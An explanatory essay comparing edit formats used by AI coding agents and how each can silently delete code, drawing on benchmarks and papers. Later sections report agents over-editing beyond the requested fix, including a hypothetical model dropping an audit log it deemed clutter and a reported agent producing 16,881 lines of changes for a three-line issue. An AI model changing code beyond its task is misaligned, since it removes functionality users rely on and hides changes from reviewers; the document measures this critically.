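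Patches that don't apply are still a problem for recent models. In *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) gave eight models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, 46 real security flaws to fix. Failure to apply was one of the two main reasons patches failed, and the researchers attribute it largely to hallucination. The models fixed 37.7% of the flaws on average in a single attempt. They fixed 66.0% with feedback on failed patches and help finding the relevant code, but this figure doesn't show how much each kind of help contributed.

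### When the patcher trusts the line number

A wrong line number can make a patcher delete the wrong function, unless the patcher also checks the text. Suppose a user asks the agent to remove the function `void`, which occupies lines 19 to 23. The model correctly lists the five lines, each with a minus, but gives line 12 as the start of the hunk in the header. A patcher that compares the text will either reject the edit or find `void` further down. A patcher that uses only the line number will delete lines 12 to 16, which are the whole of `refund`.

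The resulting file is valid Python and still contains `void`. A user who reviews the model's diff instead of the changed file will see the correct function marked for removal.

A line number can be wrong because the model miscounted or because the file has changed since the model read it. In *Why does the Agent need to write the code it removes*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user asked why the agent couldn't just tell the tool to remove lines 200 to 300, and was told that one edit can shift the lines that a later edit refers to. *SWE-Tester* (2026), which trains models to write tests that reproduce bugs, uses search-and-replace because models often struggle with the precise line numbers in unified diffs.

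A patcher that checks the text may still need the line number if the text is repeated. In payments.py, the `gateway.send` line and the audit line below it occur together three times, so if a hunk contains only those two lines, the patcher needs the line number in the hunk's header to find the right function. With three lines of context on each side, the hunk would also include `def refund` and the line that builds the request, which occur only once.

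### OpenAI's patch format

OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1* describes a diff format called V4A, which has no line numbers. Removed and added lines are marked as in a unified diff, with three lines of context on each side by default. If that isn't enough to identify the place, the model adds a header naming the class or function. A patch that stops the logging of refunds could be as short as this:

```
*** Begin Patch
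*** Update File: payments.py
@@ def refund(payment_id, amount):
-    audit.log(request, result)
*** End Patch
```

The header makes the patcher start searching below the first line of `refund`, so the first audit line it finds is line 15. This patch leaves out the usual context, as OpenAI's example does.

OpenAI published the code it used to apply such patches during training. The code rejects a hunk if its old lines are not in the file, though it allows for differences in spacing at the start and end of lines. It uses context lines only to find where the edit belongs and keeps the file's version of them, so a context line with the wrong indentation does not change the file.

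The code is less strict in other ways. It takes the first match without checking for others, and it ignores a header that it can't find. The header has to repeat the whole line, so if the model shortens it to `@@ def refund`, the code searches from the top of the file, deletes the audit line in `charge` and reports "Done!". Including three lines of context would have prevented the wrong deletion.

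A patch can also remove a whole file without listing any of its lines, with the instruction `*** Delete File: payments.py`. Adding a file can overwrite an existing one, because the code that should refuse this checks only the files that the same patch updates or deletes. An instruction to add payments.py, followed by a single function, would overwrite all 23 lines of the existing file.

OpenAI's *Apply Patch*, a current guide with examples for GPT-6 Astra, uses the same format, but the developer's harness applies the patches. The guide's sample code won't create a file that already exists and includes a setting that requires approval for edits. Deleting a file still doesn't require a diff. The guide suggests making backups or working in a scratch copy.

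### Pass rates with and without line numbers

Cheng and colleagues measured how well a small model could learn different diff formats. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B for each format on about 59,000 Python edits, then tested the copies on four sets of editing and bug-fixing tasks. The table shows the average pass@1.

| What the model writes | How the patcher finds the place | Pass rate |
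|---|---|---|
| Whole file | No search needed | 57.1% |
| Diff without context | Line numbers | 14.1% |
| Diff without context, input lines numbered | Line numbers | 31.1% |
| Diff with three context lines | Line numbers | 33.2% |
| Diff with three context lines, input lines numbered | Line numbers | 37.7% |
| Shortest unique quotation | Text | 45.7% |
| Quotation with at least three context lines | Text | 54.4% |

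Before any fine-tuning, the model scored 48.7% when writing whole files, so every copy trained on line-numbered diffs did worse than the original. The researchers give two reasons. Models struggle to produce exact line numbers, even when every line of the input is numbered. Diffs also consist of arbitrary fragments, which are unnatural output for a model trained mostly on complete, well-formed code. The second reason would explain why formats that locate edits by text still scored lower than whole files. To reduce fragmentation, the researchers then designed formats that rewrite complete blocks or functions.

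The gaps were smaller with a larger model, the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, but whole files still scored highest (63.9%) and line-numbered diffs lowest (at best 48.5%). Quotations with three context lines scored 62.2%.

Line numbers scored low partly because the patcher followed them without checking the text. An ordinary patcher would have moved some hunks to the right place and rejected others. With text anchors, the model often quoted too little to identify a single place, so the patcher rejected the edit.

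The two highest diff scores, 45.7% and 54.4%, come from formats that locate the edit by text and have the model rewrite a quoted block as a unit. When the researchers instead mixed context lines with plus and minus lines, as in a unified diff, the scores fell to 41.4% and 45.1%. The researchers think the unchanged lines between the changed ones disoriented the model.

The style that makes accidental deletion harder was therefore also harder for a model of this size to write correctly. The experiment measured only whether the code passed its tests, so it doesn't show which style lost more content. The inputs were also short, averaging about 60 to 320 tokens depending on the benchmark, so regenerating the whole file put little content at risk.

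### How the best format varies with the task and the model

Glukhov, Bogomolov and colleagues (2025), in *Diff-XYZ*, separated the skill of handling diffs from the skill of deciding what to change. They took 1,000 real changes to files in five programming languages, most of the files between 40 and 1,000 lines long. Each change fits the equation

new code − old code = diff

and each of the benchmark's three tasks gives the model two of these and asks for the third. In Apply, the model works out the new code, and in Anti-Apply it recovers the old code. In Diff Generation, it sees both versions and writes the diff.

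The table shows how often the model's diff produced exactly the right file, ignoring blank lines. The second format replaces the numbers in the header with dots, and the third uses the words ADD, DEL and CON (for context) in place of plus, minus and space.

| Correct files (%) | Unified diff | No line numbers | Word markers | Search-and-replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 82 | 83 | 66 | 94 |
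| GPT-4.1 | 81 | 69 | 8 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50 | 44 | 0 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 23 | 17 | 1 | 68 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 6 | 5 | 0 | 28 |

Search-and-replace worked best for the larger models, but GPT-4.1 nano did far better with unified diffs. The smallest Qwen model, with 0.5 billion parameters, almost never produced a correct file in any format. The ranking of formats also changed with the task. Word markers were the worst format for Claude 4 Sonnet when it wrote diffs, but the best when it used them to recover old code, scoring 93% compared with 87% for search-and-replace.

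Glukhov and colleagues suggest that search-and-replace is easier because each edit stands alone, whereas a unified diff also needs correct line counts and hunks in the right order. GPT-4.1 scored lower without line numbers, even though their patcher used the numbers only when it had to choose between several places, which happened in less than 1% of cases. They suggest that writing the numbers may have helped the model keep its hunks in order.

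A separate test of unified diffs shows how many incorrect diffs a patcher applies. The figures below are based on the share of diffs that applied and the share that produced the right file.

| Model | Correct | Applied, wrong file | Not applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 85% | 4% | 11% |
| GPT-4.1 | 76% | 3% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% | 13% | 16% |
| GPT-4o | 38% | 20% | 42% |

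The middle column contains silent errors, but not all of them are deletions. For example, a diff that leaves out a necessary change still applies. The models were given the correct new file, so an agent that also has to work out the change could do worse. However, these models date from 2024 and 2025 and answered in a single pass without extended reasoning, so current ones would probably make fewer mistakes.

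A model's familiarity with a format also affects how well it edits. When the prompt did not describe unified diffs, GPT-4.1 wrote OpenAI's own format in more than half of the cases, and its score in this test dropped from 76% to 34%. Willison (2026) notes that Claude's edit tool uses search-and-replace, while Codex uses OpenAI's patch tool, which OpenAI's models are trained to use. He asks whether independent harnesses should therefore offer several edit tools and choose one to suit the model.

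### Checking a line number against the line

A harness can make line numbers safer by requiring the model to quote the line as well. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), by two Microsoft teams, uses this method for the suggestions that Copilot shows while a developer types. The model sees the file with numbered lines and writes edits like this one:

```
payments.py:14
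-    result = gateway.send(request)
+    result = gateway.send(request, timeout=timeout)
```

Every edit must contain at least one removed line. In the teams' early experiments, this requirement reduced off-by-one-line edits, though they give no figures. Under their validity rules, an edit has a critical error if its first removed line doesn't match the line at the given line number.

The check can't detect when the model has chosen the wrong line. In internal testing, the model sometimes wrote the right code but inserted it one or a few lines from where it belonged. For example, it placed a password field before the email field instead of after it.

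The format also makes insertions slightly riskier. To insert a line, the model removes a neighbouring line and writes it back together with the new one. If it omits the old line, an edit that should only add code also deletes that line.

### Line tags

Line tags replace the quoted text with a short code, which saves tokens. That matters for models running on a user's own computer, as antirez points out. In *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon* (2026), the security researcher Can Bölük describes a version called Hashline, built for the coding agent oh-my-pi, which Bölük maintains. When the model reads a file, the harness adds a number and a two- or three-character hash to each line. A hash is a code calculated from the line's content. With invented hashes, `refund` might look like this:

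```
12:a3|def refund(payment_id, amount):
13:f1|    request = {"type": "refund", "id": payment_id, "amount": amount}
14:0e|    result = gateway.send(request)
15:7c|    audit.log(request, result)
16:b2|    return result
```

To change the `gateway.send` call, the model sends the harness the tag `14:0e` and the replacement line. The harness recalculates the hash of line 14 and rejects the edit if the result differs from `0e`. If the user has since added an import at the top of the file, line 14 now contains the request and its hash is `f1`, so the harness overwrites nothing. A model that writes `15:0e` by mistake also gets an error.

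The check can fail by chance. If the hash has two hexadecimal digits, it has only 256 possible values, so about one changed line in 256 would keep its old hash. Repeated lines are a more serious weakness. The three audit lines in payments.py have the same content, so they have the same hash. If the model writes `8:7c` instead of the correct `15:7c`, the check passes and the edit changes `charge`.

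Line tags don't prevent omissions either. The model can replace a range by naming only its first and last lines, such as `12:a3` to `16:b2`. If the new version of `refund` has no audit line, the harness deletes the old audit line even though the model never wrote it out. The model can delete 100 lines this way with no more writing than it needs to delete two, whereas in a unified diff it would have to mark each deleted line with a minus.

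### Bölük's benchmark

Bölük compared line tags with search-and-replace and OpenAI's patch format in February 2026. Each task started with a random file from the source code of React, a JavaScript library for building web interfaces. A program introduced a small bug, for example by swapping an operator, flipping a true-or-false value or removing an early `return`. The agent had to fix the bug from a description in plain English. Each of the 16 models attempted all 180 tasks three times with each edit tool, in a fresh session every time.

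OpenAI's patch format performed worst for nearly every model. Line tags matched or beat search-and-replace for most models, and the weakest models gained the most. Grok Code Fast 1's score rose from 6.7% with the patch format to 68.3% with line tags. Grok 4 Fast wrote 61% fewer output tokens, which Bölük attributes to fewer retries after failed edits.

The large gain for Grok Code Fast 1 comes from comparing line tags with a patch format designed for another company's models. In the same benchmark, 50.7% of Grok 4's patches and 46.2% of GLM-4.7's failed. Line tags had a smaller advantage over search-and-replace where Bölük gives a figure. Gemini 3 Flash scored 78.3% with line tags, 5 percentage points higher than with search-and-replace. Bölük built the line-tag format being tested, and later tests of line tags have had mixed results.

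The benchmark can detect unintended deletions because it compares the finished file with the original from before the bug was introduced, both as written and after automatic formatting. An agent that fixes the bug but drops a comment or an untested line fails, even if every test would pass. The comparison can also reject a correct fix that is written differently, though the bugs are simple enough that most fixes restore the original code. The success rates count all failures alike, so they don't show how many of the failed files had lost something.

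## Structured edits that name a function or block

Line tags can't distinguish the three audit lines in payments.py by content because the lines are identical. But the functions containing them have different names, which a structured edit uses to locate the change. The model names `refund` as the function to replace, without quoting text or giving a line number, and the harness finds where the function begins and ends.

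### From a name to a range of lines

To find a function, the harness runs a parser over the file. The parser builds a syntax tree (AST), which places each part of the program inside the part that contains it: statements inside functions, and functions inside classes. Each node of the tree records where its code starts and stops. For an invented file with two kinds of cache, the top of the tree might look like this:

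```
file                     lines 1-14
  class LRUCache         lines 1-9
    function __init__    lines 2-4
    function get         lines 6-9
  class FileCache        lines 12-14
    function get         lines 13-14
```

Suppose the model submits an edit to replace `LRUCache.get`. The harness looks for a class called `LRUCache`, then for a function called `get` inside that class, which is on lines 6 to 9. It keeps lines 1 to 5 and 10 to 14 as they are and puts the model's new code between them. If the user has just added an import at the top of the file, the function is now on lines 7 to 10, but the harness still finds it by name.

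*CODESTRUCT* (Kim, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of tools built at Amazon Web Services (AWS) that work this way. The edit tool can insert, replace or remove a named unit. If it can't find the name, it returns an error. Otherwise it indents the new code to match the old, makes the change and parses the result. It saves the file only if the result has no syntax errors, so it doesn't save an edit that drops a closing bracket.

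### Replacing `refund` by name

To add the timeout in payments.py, a model could send this edit:

```
file: payments.py
operation: replace
target: refund
code:
def refund(payment_id, amount, timeout=30):
    request = {"type": "refund", "id": payment_id, "amount": amount}
    result = gateway.send(request, timeout=timeout)
    return result
```

The harness replaces lines 12 to 16 with these four lines. `charge` and `void` are safe because they lie outside the named function, so the model can't delete `void` by stopping too early. But the replacement omits the audit line inside `refund`, and the syntax check can't catch this because the function is still valid Python without it.

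A careful search-and-replace edit would have put fewer lines at risk. An edit that quotes only lines 12 to 14 cannot delete the audit line, whereas one that names `refund` replaces all five lines of the function. If a search-and-replace edit quoted the whole function, a model that failed to recall the audit line would probably omit it from the quotation too, and an exact matcher would then reject the edit. A structured edit lacks this check because the model names the function without quoting its current text.

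Naming the wrong block can put even more code at risk. If the model targets the class `LRUCache` but supplies only a new `get`, the harness deletes `__init__`. Deleting code by name also takes very little output. In an example from Kim and colleagues, deleting the outdated function `authenticate` takes about 44 lines of quoted text with search-and-replace and about two lines by name. The shorter edit saves tokens, but 44 correctly quoted lines are good evidence that the model has picked the function it meant to delete.

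A harness can recover some of this protection by combining the name of a block with a quotation from it. Kiro, a code editor from AWS, has an operation called `replace_in_node` for edits inside a named block. The line `result = gateway.send(request)` occurs three times in payments.py but only once in `refund`. If a harness searched only that function, it could accept the single line as an anchor, and the edit would put no other code at risk of deletion.

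Another safeguard covers the function's signature, the line that gives its name and parameters. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) presents an agent called OpenDev, whose replacement tool keeps the old signature by default. This prevents a rewrite from dropping a parameter that other code relies on. For the timeout request, however, the model has to turn the default off. Otherwise the new body would use `timeout` without the signature defining it, and every refund would crash.

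### Functions that share a name

The cache file has two functions called `get`, so a model that leaves out the class name could change the wrong one. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, measured how often such mix-ups happen in 640 edits to 224 real Python files. Althoubi set the correct result of each edit in advance, and no model had to decide what to change, so any wrong result came from the way the edit was applied.

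Edits that named a function changed the wrong function with the same name 12.7% of the time, even though the files had not changed since the edits were written. Exact search-and-replace and unified diffs never changed the wrong place, including when Althoubi shifted lines or changed the indentation. Edits that used line numbers damaged 99.1% of the files after the lines shifted by one.

The 12.7% depends on which functions the test included, so it is not an error rate for agents. Adding the class name should prevent many of the collisions, but it can't prevent all of them because Python allows the same name twice in one class. For example, a property that can be both read and set usually has two functions with the same name.

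The safest response to an ambiguous name is to reject the edit. When a name matches several functions, one version of Serena, an add-on that gives agents tools for working with named parts of a program, returns all their locations and replaces none of them, according to Glama's *replace symbol body*. The edit algorithm that Kim and colleagues published has a step for a name that matches nothing, but none for a name that matches several things.

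Stricter matching also reduced errors in edits that quote the text to be replaced. When Althoubi let the harness take the first match, exact search-and-replace changed the wrong place in 2.0% of trials instead of none. Approximate matching had an error rate of 2.3% on single changes and 39% on edits with several parts, where each part quoted less text. Althoubi then built a stricter tool that accepts an approximate match only if it is at least 90% similar to the quotation and beats the next best match by 20 percentage points. That tool made one silent error in 8,320 trials. However, it applied only 51% of single edits to files that had changed, compared with 98% for loose matching, and an agent would have to retry the edits it didn't apply.

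### CodeStruct on real bug fixes

Kim and colleagues tested CodeStruct on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The comparison agent had ordinary text tools plus a map of each project's files and functions, so both agents had help finding the right file. The table shows the share of tasks solved and the average number of failed edit calls per task.

| Model | Solved with text tools | Solved with CodeStruct | Failed edits with text tools | Failed edits with CodeStruct |
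|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.0% | 67.2% | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 60.4% | 62.0% | 1.13 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5-nano | 19.6% | 40.4% | 0.91 | 1.09 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 61.2% | 66.2% | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-32B | 14.8% | 16.0% | 13.0 | 10.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.2% | 13.0% | 14.2 | 12.0 |

GPT-5's gain of six tasks could be chance, but GPT-5-nano's gain is much too large for that. GPT-5-nano ended 233 tasks without a patch when using text tools, but only 36 with CodeStruct. It made slightly more failed edits with CodeStruct because it kept trying where it had given up with text tools.

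CodeStruct lowered the cost of the runs by 19.5% for GPT-5 and 32.6% for GPT-5-mini, but raised it by 40.8% for GPT-5-nano. On a second benchmark of 135 programming conversations, all six models scored higher with CodeStruct, though four of them solved only one more task.

CodeStruct also includes a tool for reading code by name, which explains much of its effect. When the researchers removed only the edit tool, GPT-5-mini's score fell from 62.0% to 60.6%. When they removed only the reading tool, it fell to 56.8%, lower than with text tools alone. They suspect that the agent's instructions were still written as if it could read by name. The edit tool had a larger effect on cost than the reading tool. The cost was $102 with both tools, $109 without the reading tool and $141 without the edit tool.

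The failed edits in the table are mostly rejected calls, so GPT-5's drop from 0.85 to 0.10 failed edits per task saves time and money but doesn't show that it lost less code. The cause of the drop is also uncertain. The researchers attribute it to quotations that matched nothing or matched several places, but they report that neither error message appeared in their logs. The pass rates don't show whether code was lost either, because they measure only whether tests pass.

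### Training models to rewrite whole blocks

Cheng and colleagues designed two formats that use syntax trees to make each edit a complete unit of code, because ordinary diffs had scored below whole files in their first experiment. The unit is normally a function in FuncDiff, while BlockDiff also allows smaller blocks such as a loop or an `if` statement.

The parser is needed only to prepare training examples. A program compares the old and new versions of a file and finds the smallest block that contains each change. If the block's text occurs more than once in the file, the program adds neighbouring blocks, then the enclosing block, until the text is unique. The model learns to quote the old block and write the new one. When the trained model edits a file, the harness only searches for the quoted text and rejects the edit if the text is missing or appears more than once.

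To change the timeout in payments.py, an edit in either format would quote all five lines of `refund`, because the function contains no smaller block. As with search-and-replace, the harness can check the quoted text against the file, which it can't do when the edit gives only a name. But the same five lines are still at risk of unintended deletion.

The third idea, AdaEdit, trains a model to choose between a diff and the whole file. For each training example, the researchers kept whichever version was shorter:

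E = the shorter of C′ and Diff(C, C′), measured in tokens

where C is the old file and C′ the new one. The table gives average pass rates on the same four sets of Python tasks as in the first experiment. The last column shows how many tokens the 7-billion-parameter model wrote on 80 tasks with longer files.

| Format | 7-billion model | 14-billion model | Tokens on longer files |
|---|---|---|---|
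| Whole file | 57.1% | 63.9% | 648 |
| Quotation with three context lines | 54.4% | 62.2% | 613 |
| BlockDiff | 56.0% | 64.1% | 570 |
| FuncDiff | 57.3% | 64.9% | 547 |
| BlockDiff with AdaEdit | 57.6% | 63.9% | 466 |
| FuncDiff with AdaEdit | 58.0% | 64.7% | 482 |

FuncDiff matched the accuracy of whole-file rewriting, which no line-based diff in the study did. In a smaller test on JavaScript, FuncDiff alone scored 63.8%, against 66.1% for whole files, but with AdaEdit it reached 67.7%. The paper reports that AdaEdit saves over 30% on long code. On these 80 tasks, the saving was 28% with BlockDiff and 26% with FuncDiff. "Long" here means more than 300 tokens, which is still a short file.

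AdaEdit chooses whichever is shorter, a diff or a rewrite of the whole file, without considering how much unchanged code the edit puts at risk. The diff was shorter in only 24% of the training examples with BlockDiff and 19% with FuncDiff, so the model learned to rewrite the whole file most of the time. This is reasonable for a 20-line script, which has little code to lose. A harness meant to prevent deletions would need a rule that also counts the unchanged lines the model has to write again.

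Models don't seem to choose the shorter edit format well without training. GPT-5 chose correctly 57% of the time when given an explanation of the formats and asked for the shorter one, compared with 91% for the trained 7-billion-parameter model.

### How wide the exposed region should be

An edit region can be too narrow, leaving out code that has to change, or too wide, making the model rewrite code that was already right. *How Should Diffusion Language Models Edit Code?* tested the two errors separately using masked diffusion models, whereas most agents use models that write from left to right. A masked diffusion model starts with blank slots and fills them over several rounds, using the text on both sides, so it can leave most of a file fixed and fill in only the gaps.

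The researchers took 142 Python tasks that required changes in at least two places. They used the reference solutions to work out exactly which lines had to change, and gave the model those regions to fill. The model could also see the original file. The researchers then altered the regions and kept everything else the same.

| Regions the model could change | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Exactly the right ones | 25.4% |
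| The right ones and one unnecessary one | 20.4% |
| The right ones and two unnecessary ones | 8.5% |
| Each region one line wider on both sides | 7.7% |
| One required region missing | 6.3% |

The last result is unsurprising, since the model had no way to make one of the required changes. It is more striking that widening the edits lost the model more than two thirds of its successes, when it only had to reproduce a line or so on each side of every change and could see the original lines.

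Finding the regions was also difficult. When a model had to choose them, the combined system solved 10.6% of the tasks, slightly fewer than plain search-and-replace (11.3%). The search-and-replace model picked regions that touched every place that needed editing in only 31 of the 142 tasks.

The size of these effects probably doesn't carry over to current agents. The models were weak, solving only 3.5% of the same tasks when they wrote whole files, and the researchers limit their result on widening to their own way of filling gaps. A strong model asked to copy one neighbouring line will almost always get it right. Cheng and colleagues found a small effect in the opposite direction with ordinary models. All three models they trained scored slightly higher with FuncDiff, which exposes whole functions, than with BlockDiff.

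In any format where the harness preserves everything outside the edited region, a larger region can cover more changes but exposes more lines to accidental deletion. Naming a function is a compromise, because the region covers every change inside that function, but a one-line fix in a 200-line function exposes 199 lines that should stay the same. For long functions, an edit inside the named block is therefore safer than replacing the whole block.

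### Languages, broken files and comments

A harness needs a parser for every language it edits. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* explains that OpenDev relies on existing language servers because its developers considered it infeasible to write their own parsers. Serena also relies on existing language servers and supports over 30 programming languages, according to its page in Anthropic's plugin directory (*Serena*).

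A language server can't reliably find every use of a function until it has indexed the project. *Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?* (2026) describes a helper function used across 108 TypeScript files. For about ten seconds after starting, the server reported only one reference to it. An agent that queried the server during that time could mistake the function for dead code and delete it. The same study found no benefit from language-server lookups on six small bug fixes, where an agent with text search alone solved 83% and one that also had the server solved 58%. Six fixes are too few to establish whether lookups help, and the study did not test editing code by name.

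Kim and colleagues say that CodeStruct's structured tools also can't help with a file that already contains a syntax error, though they expect such files to be rare in committed code. Syntax errors are more common in the middle of a job, for example after a failed merge, and an agent then has to go back to text edits or rewrite the file. BlockDiff and FuncDiff avoid this problem because they apply edits as text.

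Comments are easy to misplace, because a comment above a function often isn't part of the function's node. According to the instructions for Serena's replacement tool, as reproduced by Glama, a function's body includes its signature but no preceding comments or imports. If a model deletes a function by name, the comment describing it can stay behind and appear to describe the next function. If the model replaces the function and repeats the comment in the new code, the file will contain the comment twice. Some older tools that compare syntax trees ignore comments, which is one reason Cheng and colleagues chose to work from the text.

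### Prose and structured data

In ordinary prose, an edit can name a section by its heading instead of a function, but a section may run to several pages, so replacing a whole one puts a lot of text at risk. For scientific papers written in LaTeX, *PatchWrite* (2026) limits how much text each edit can change, and the program restores the previous version unless the document compiles and passes a check on its evidence. The limit is the main protection against deletions, because a document still compiles when a paragraph has lost a sentence.

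*How Should Diffusion Language Models Edit Code?* includes a small test of how badly chosen regions affect edits to prose. On 64 edits to Wikipedia text, the model kept 95% of the text outside the required changes when given the correct regions, but only 82% when another model chose them. Search-and-replace kept 97.5%, largely because only 11% of its edits could be applied.

Data files are better suited to structured edits. JSON, a common format for settings and records, has a standard for this called JSON Patch. *What Else Needs Fixing?* (2026) describes each edit as an operation (such as `add`, `remove` or `replace`), the path of the item and, where needed, a value. Everything outside that path stays the same.

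Paths into lists are risky, though, because they use positions. Suppose a settings file has an allowlist of five users, `["ana", "ben", "cho", "dev", "eli"]`, and the agent has to remove `cho` and `dev`. Positions count from 0, so it writes:

```
[
  {"op": "remove", "path": "/allowlist/2"},
  {"op": "remove", "path": "/allowlist/3"}
]
```

The first operation removes `cho`, and the names after it move up one position. Position 3 now holds `eli`, so the second operation removes the wrong user and `dev` keeps access. The result is valid JSON, and the harness reports no error.

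JSON Patch can catch this error with its `test` operation, which compares an item with an expected value and is listed in the instructions for models in *CASSANDRA* (2026). If the agent had tested for `dev` at position 3 between the two removals, the patch would have failed, because that position held `eli` by then. A harness can also restrict where a model may write. *PatchOptic for Shared-State LLM Workflows with Projected Views and Verified Structured Updates* (2026) gives the model a list of allowed paths for each step, and a separate program checks the model's operations against the rules for that step. This would stop a model that was updating one setting from removing another, but it wouldn't help with the allowlist, where both names are under the same permitted path.

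### Which tools offer structured edits

By the end of February 2026, Kiro had announced operations for inserting, replacing and deleting code by name, which its post described as available in production.

On 50 tasks, Kiro reported 30% fewer output tokens and 34% fewer model calls than with its earlier text tools. It gave no success rates or figures for lost code.

Other agents can make structured edits through Serena. Its page in Anthropic's directory shows 89,147 installs, though people who install it may not use the editing tools. *Using Serena*, from GitHub, explains how to give GitHub's agents the same tools, including one that deletes a function by name.

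The built-in editors of the best-known agents still work on text. *Harness Engineering* (2026) examined the source code of eleven agent systems as of July 2026, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. Their editors used quoted text, patches or shell commands, and the paper listed none that edits a function or block by name. GitHub Copilot's inline suggestions also use a diff format. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* reports that its developers considered tool calls but found patches more compact for code edits.

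Some tools go further and make the whole change themselves. To rename a function, the model gives only the old and new names, and the tool updates every place that uses it. The model copies no code, so it can't drop any. Kiro's *Refactoring made right* argues that generated text is unreliable for this kind of work because a single missed import can break the program. Serena also offers renaming, and with an extra plugin for JetBrains editors it can "propagate deletions", which means removing code that is no longer used. If a user asks an agent to delete one function, this could remove several others that the user never mentioned.

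## Deletions that no edit format prevents

An edit tool that applies every change correctly will still carry out any deletion the model decides on. Suppose a user again asks the agent to "add a timeout parameter to refund" in payments.py. The model notices that `charge`, `refund` and `void` all end with the same three lines, including the audit line, and replaces them with a call to a new shared helper function. It leaves the audit line out of the helper because it considers the line clutter. The harness makes exactly the edit the model intended, and the company stops logging charges, refunds and voids.

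An agent can also delete files with a shell command, which bypasses the edit format altogether.

### How much models change beyond the fix

In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) measured over-editing on 400 bugs whose smallest repair they knew in advance. They took working Python functions from BigCodeBench, a set of programming problems with tests, and made one or two small changes to each, such as altering a comparison or the end of a list slice. They kept a broken function only if it failed its tests. The smallest repair reverses these changes. Half of the repairs change a single Python token, such as a name or an operator, and none touches more than two lines.

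The researchers then compared each model's repair with the minimal one:

excess = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

C is the broken function, G is the minimal repair and M is the model's repair. The distance d between two versions is the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer version. Suppose a function has 60 tokens and the minimal repair changes one, a distance of about 0.02. A model that replaces 13 tokens has a distance of about 0.22, so its excess is 0.20, which means its unnecessary changes amount to a fifth of the function.

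The score covers only repairs that pass the tests. Added and replaced tokens raise it as well as deleted ones, so it isn't a deletion rate. It also excludes comments, so a model can delete them without raising the score.

In one task, a one-line fix was enough to pass all five tests. GPT-5.4 also passed them, but it deleted five lines and inserted 60, adding input checks, type conversions and code for missing values. This pattern was common. Among 530 working repairs with an excess of at least 0.5, 64% added broad checks or fallbacks, and 63% solved the task afresh instead of patching the existing code. About 35% changed the function's return value or its effects elsewhere, which would include losing an audit line. GPT-5.5 assigned these labels, but a person who audited 100 large repairs also found unnecessary edits in 82% of those that could be judged clearly, and valid alternative fixes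 in the rest.

### Asking or training a model to preserve code

Zhu and colleagues gave every model the tasks with two prompts. One ended with a plain request to fix the function, and the other added "but keep as much of the original code as possible". The extra clause reduced the excess in all 50 combinations of model and settings, from an average of 0.195 to 0.131, or by about a third. The pass rate also rose in 40 of the combinations, and by 2.3 percentage points on average.

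The clause helped most with the models that over-edited most. Over-editing fell from 0.299 to 0.159 for GPT-5.5 at its high reasoning setting, but barely changed for Claude Opus 4.7, which already made small edits. More reasoning reduced over-editing in some models and increased it in others.

A preservation instruction takes almost no effort to add, but it left two thirds of the excess in place. The functions averaged only about ten lines, so the experiment doesn't show how well the instruction works in a long session across many files.

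The researchers also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to make minimal repairs. They compared four methods:

- imitating the minimal repairs;
- imitating the smallest of the model's own working repairs;
- learning to prefer its smallest working repair to its largest;
- reinforcement learning, which rewarded working repairs and took off points for excess.

With e as the excess, the reward in the last method was

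r = 0.1 − e if the repair passed the tests

r = −0.2 if it failed

Under this rule, a working repair with an excess above 0.3 scored worse than a broken one. The table shows results on the kinds of bug used in training and on 20 new kinds. The last column is the score on LiveCodeBench, a general coding test on which the untrained model scored 32.6%.

| Training method | Passed, familiar bugs | Passed, new bugs | Excess, new bugs | LiveCodeBench |
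|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate minimal repairs | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
| Imitate own smallest repairs | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7% |
| Prefer smallest to largest | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

The model trained to imitate minimal repairs mostly learned to reverse the specific kinds of damage in its training data. Reinforcement learning produced small edits on unfamiliar bugs without harming general coding ability. It also reduced the average edit on real Java bugs from 51.9 to 35.3 tokens, but the model fixed only about 7% of those bugs both before and after training.

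### Refactoring inside other changes

The helper function in the opening example is a refactoring, a change to the structure of code that is meant to preserve its behaviour. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Refactoring*, used a detection tool to find 51,412 refactorings in agents' commits to open-source Java projects. Of these, 18,801 (37%) were in commits that did not state refactoring as a purpose.

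A reviewer who expects a new timeout could easily miss a line that disappeared while the agent was reorganising three functions. The 37% is not a rate of unwanted changes, though, because some new features need refactoring first. Renaming a variable also counts as refactoring, although it removes nothing.

People also mix refactoring into other work, and may do so more often than agents. In *Refactoring Runaway*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared agents' and developers' solutions to 128 Java issues, none of which asked mainly for refactoring, and found refactorings in 21% of the agents' patches and 37% of the developers'. The agents used older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so agents with newer models may behave differently.

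An average also hides the extreme cases. Tian and colleagues describe a project in which an agent was given an issue about removing three lines of dead code and produced 16,881 lines of structural changes across 89 files. Nobody can realistically check a change of that size for missing lines by reading it.

Agents' pull requests (sets of changes proposed to a project) also tend to combine several jobs. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) classified a sample of pull requests by hand. Of those made with Claude Code, 40% had more than one purpose, compared with 12% of those that people wrote without it. The most common combinations added tests to a feature, a refactoring or a bug fix, which is usually welcome.

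### Removing a feature to remove its fault

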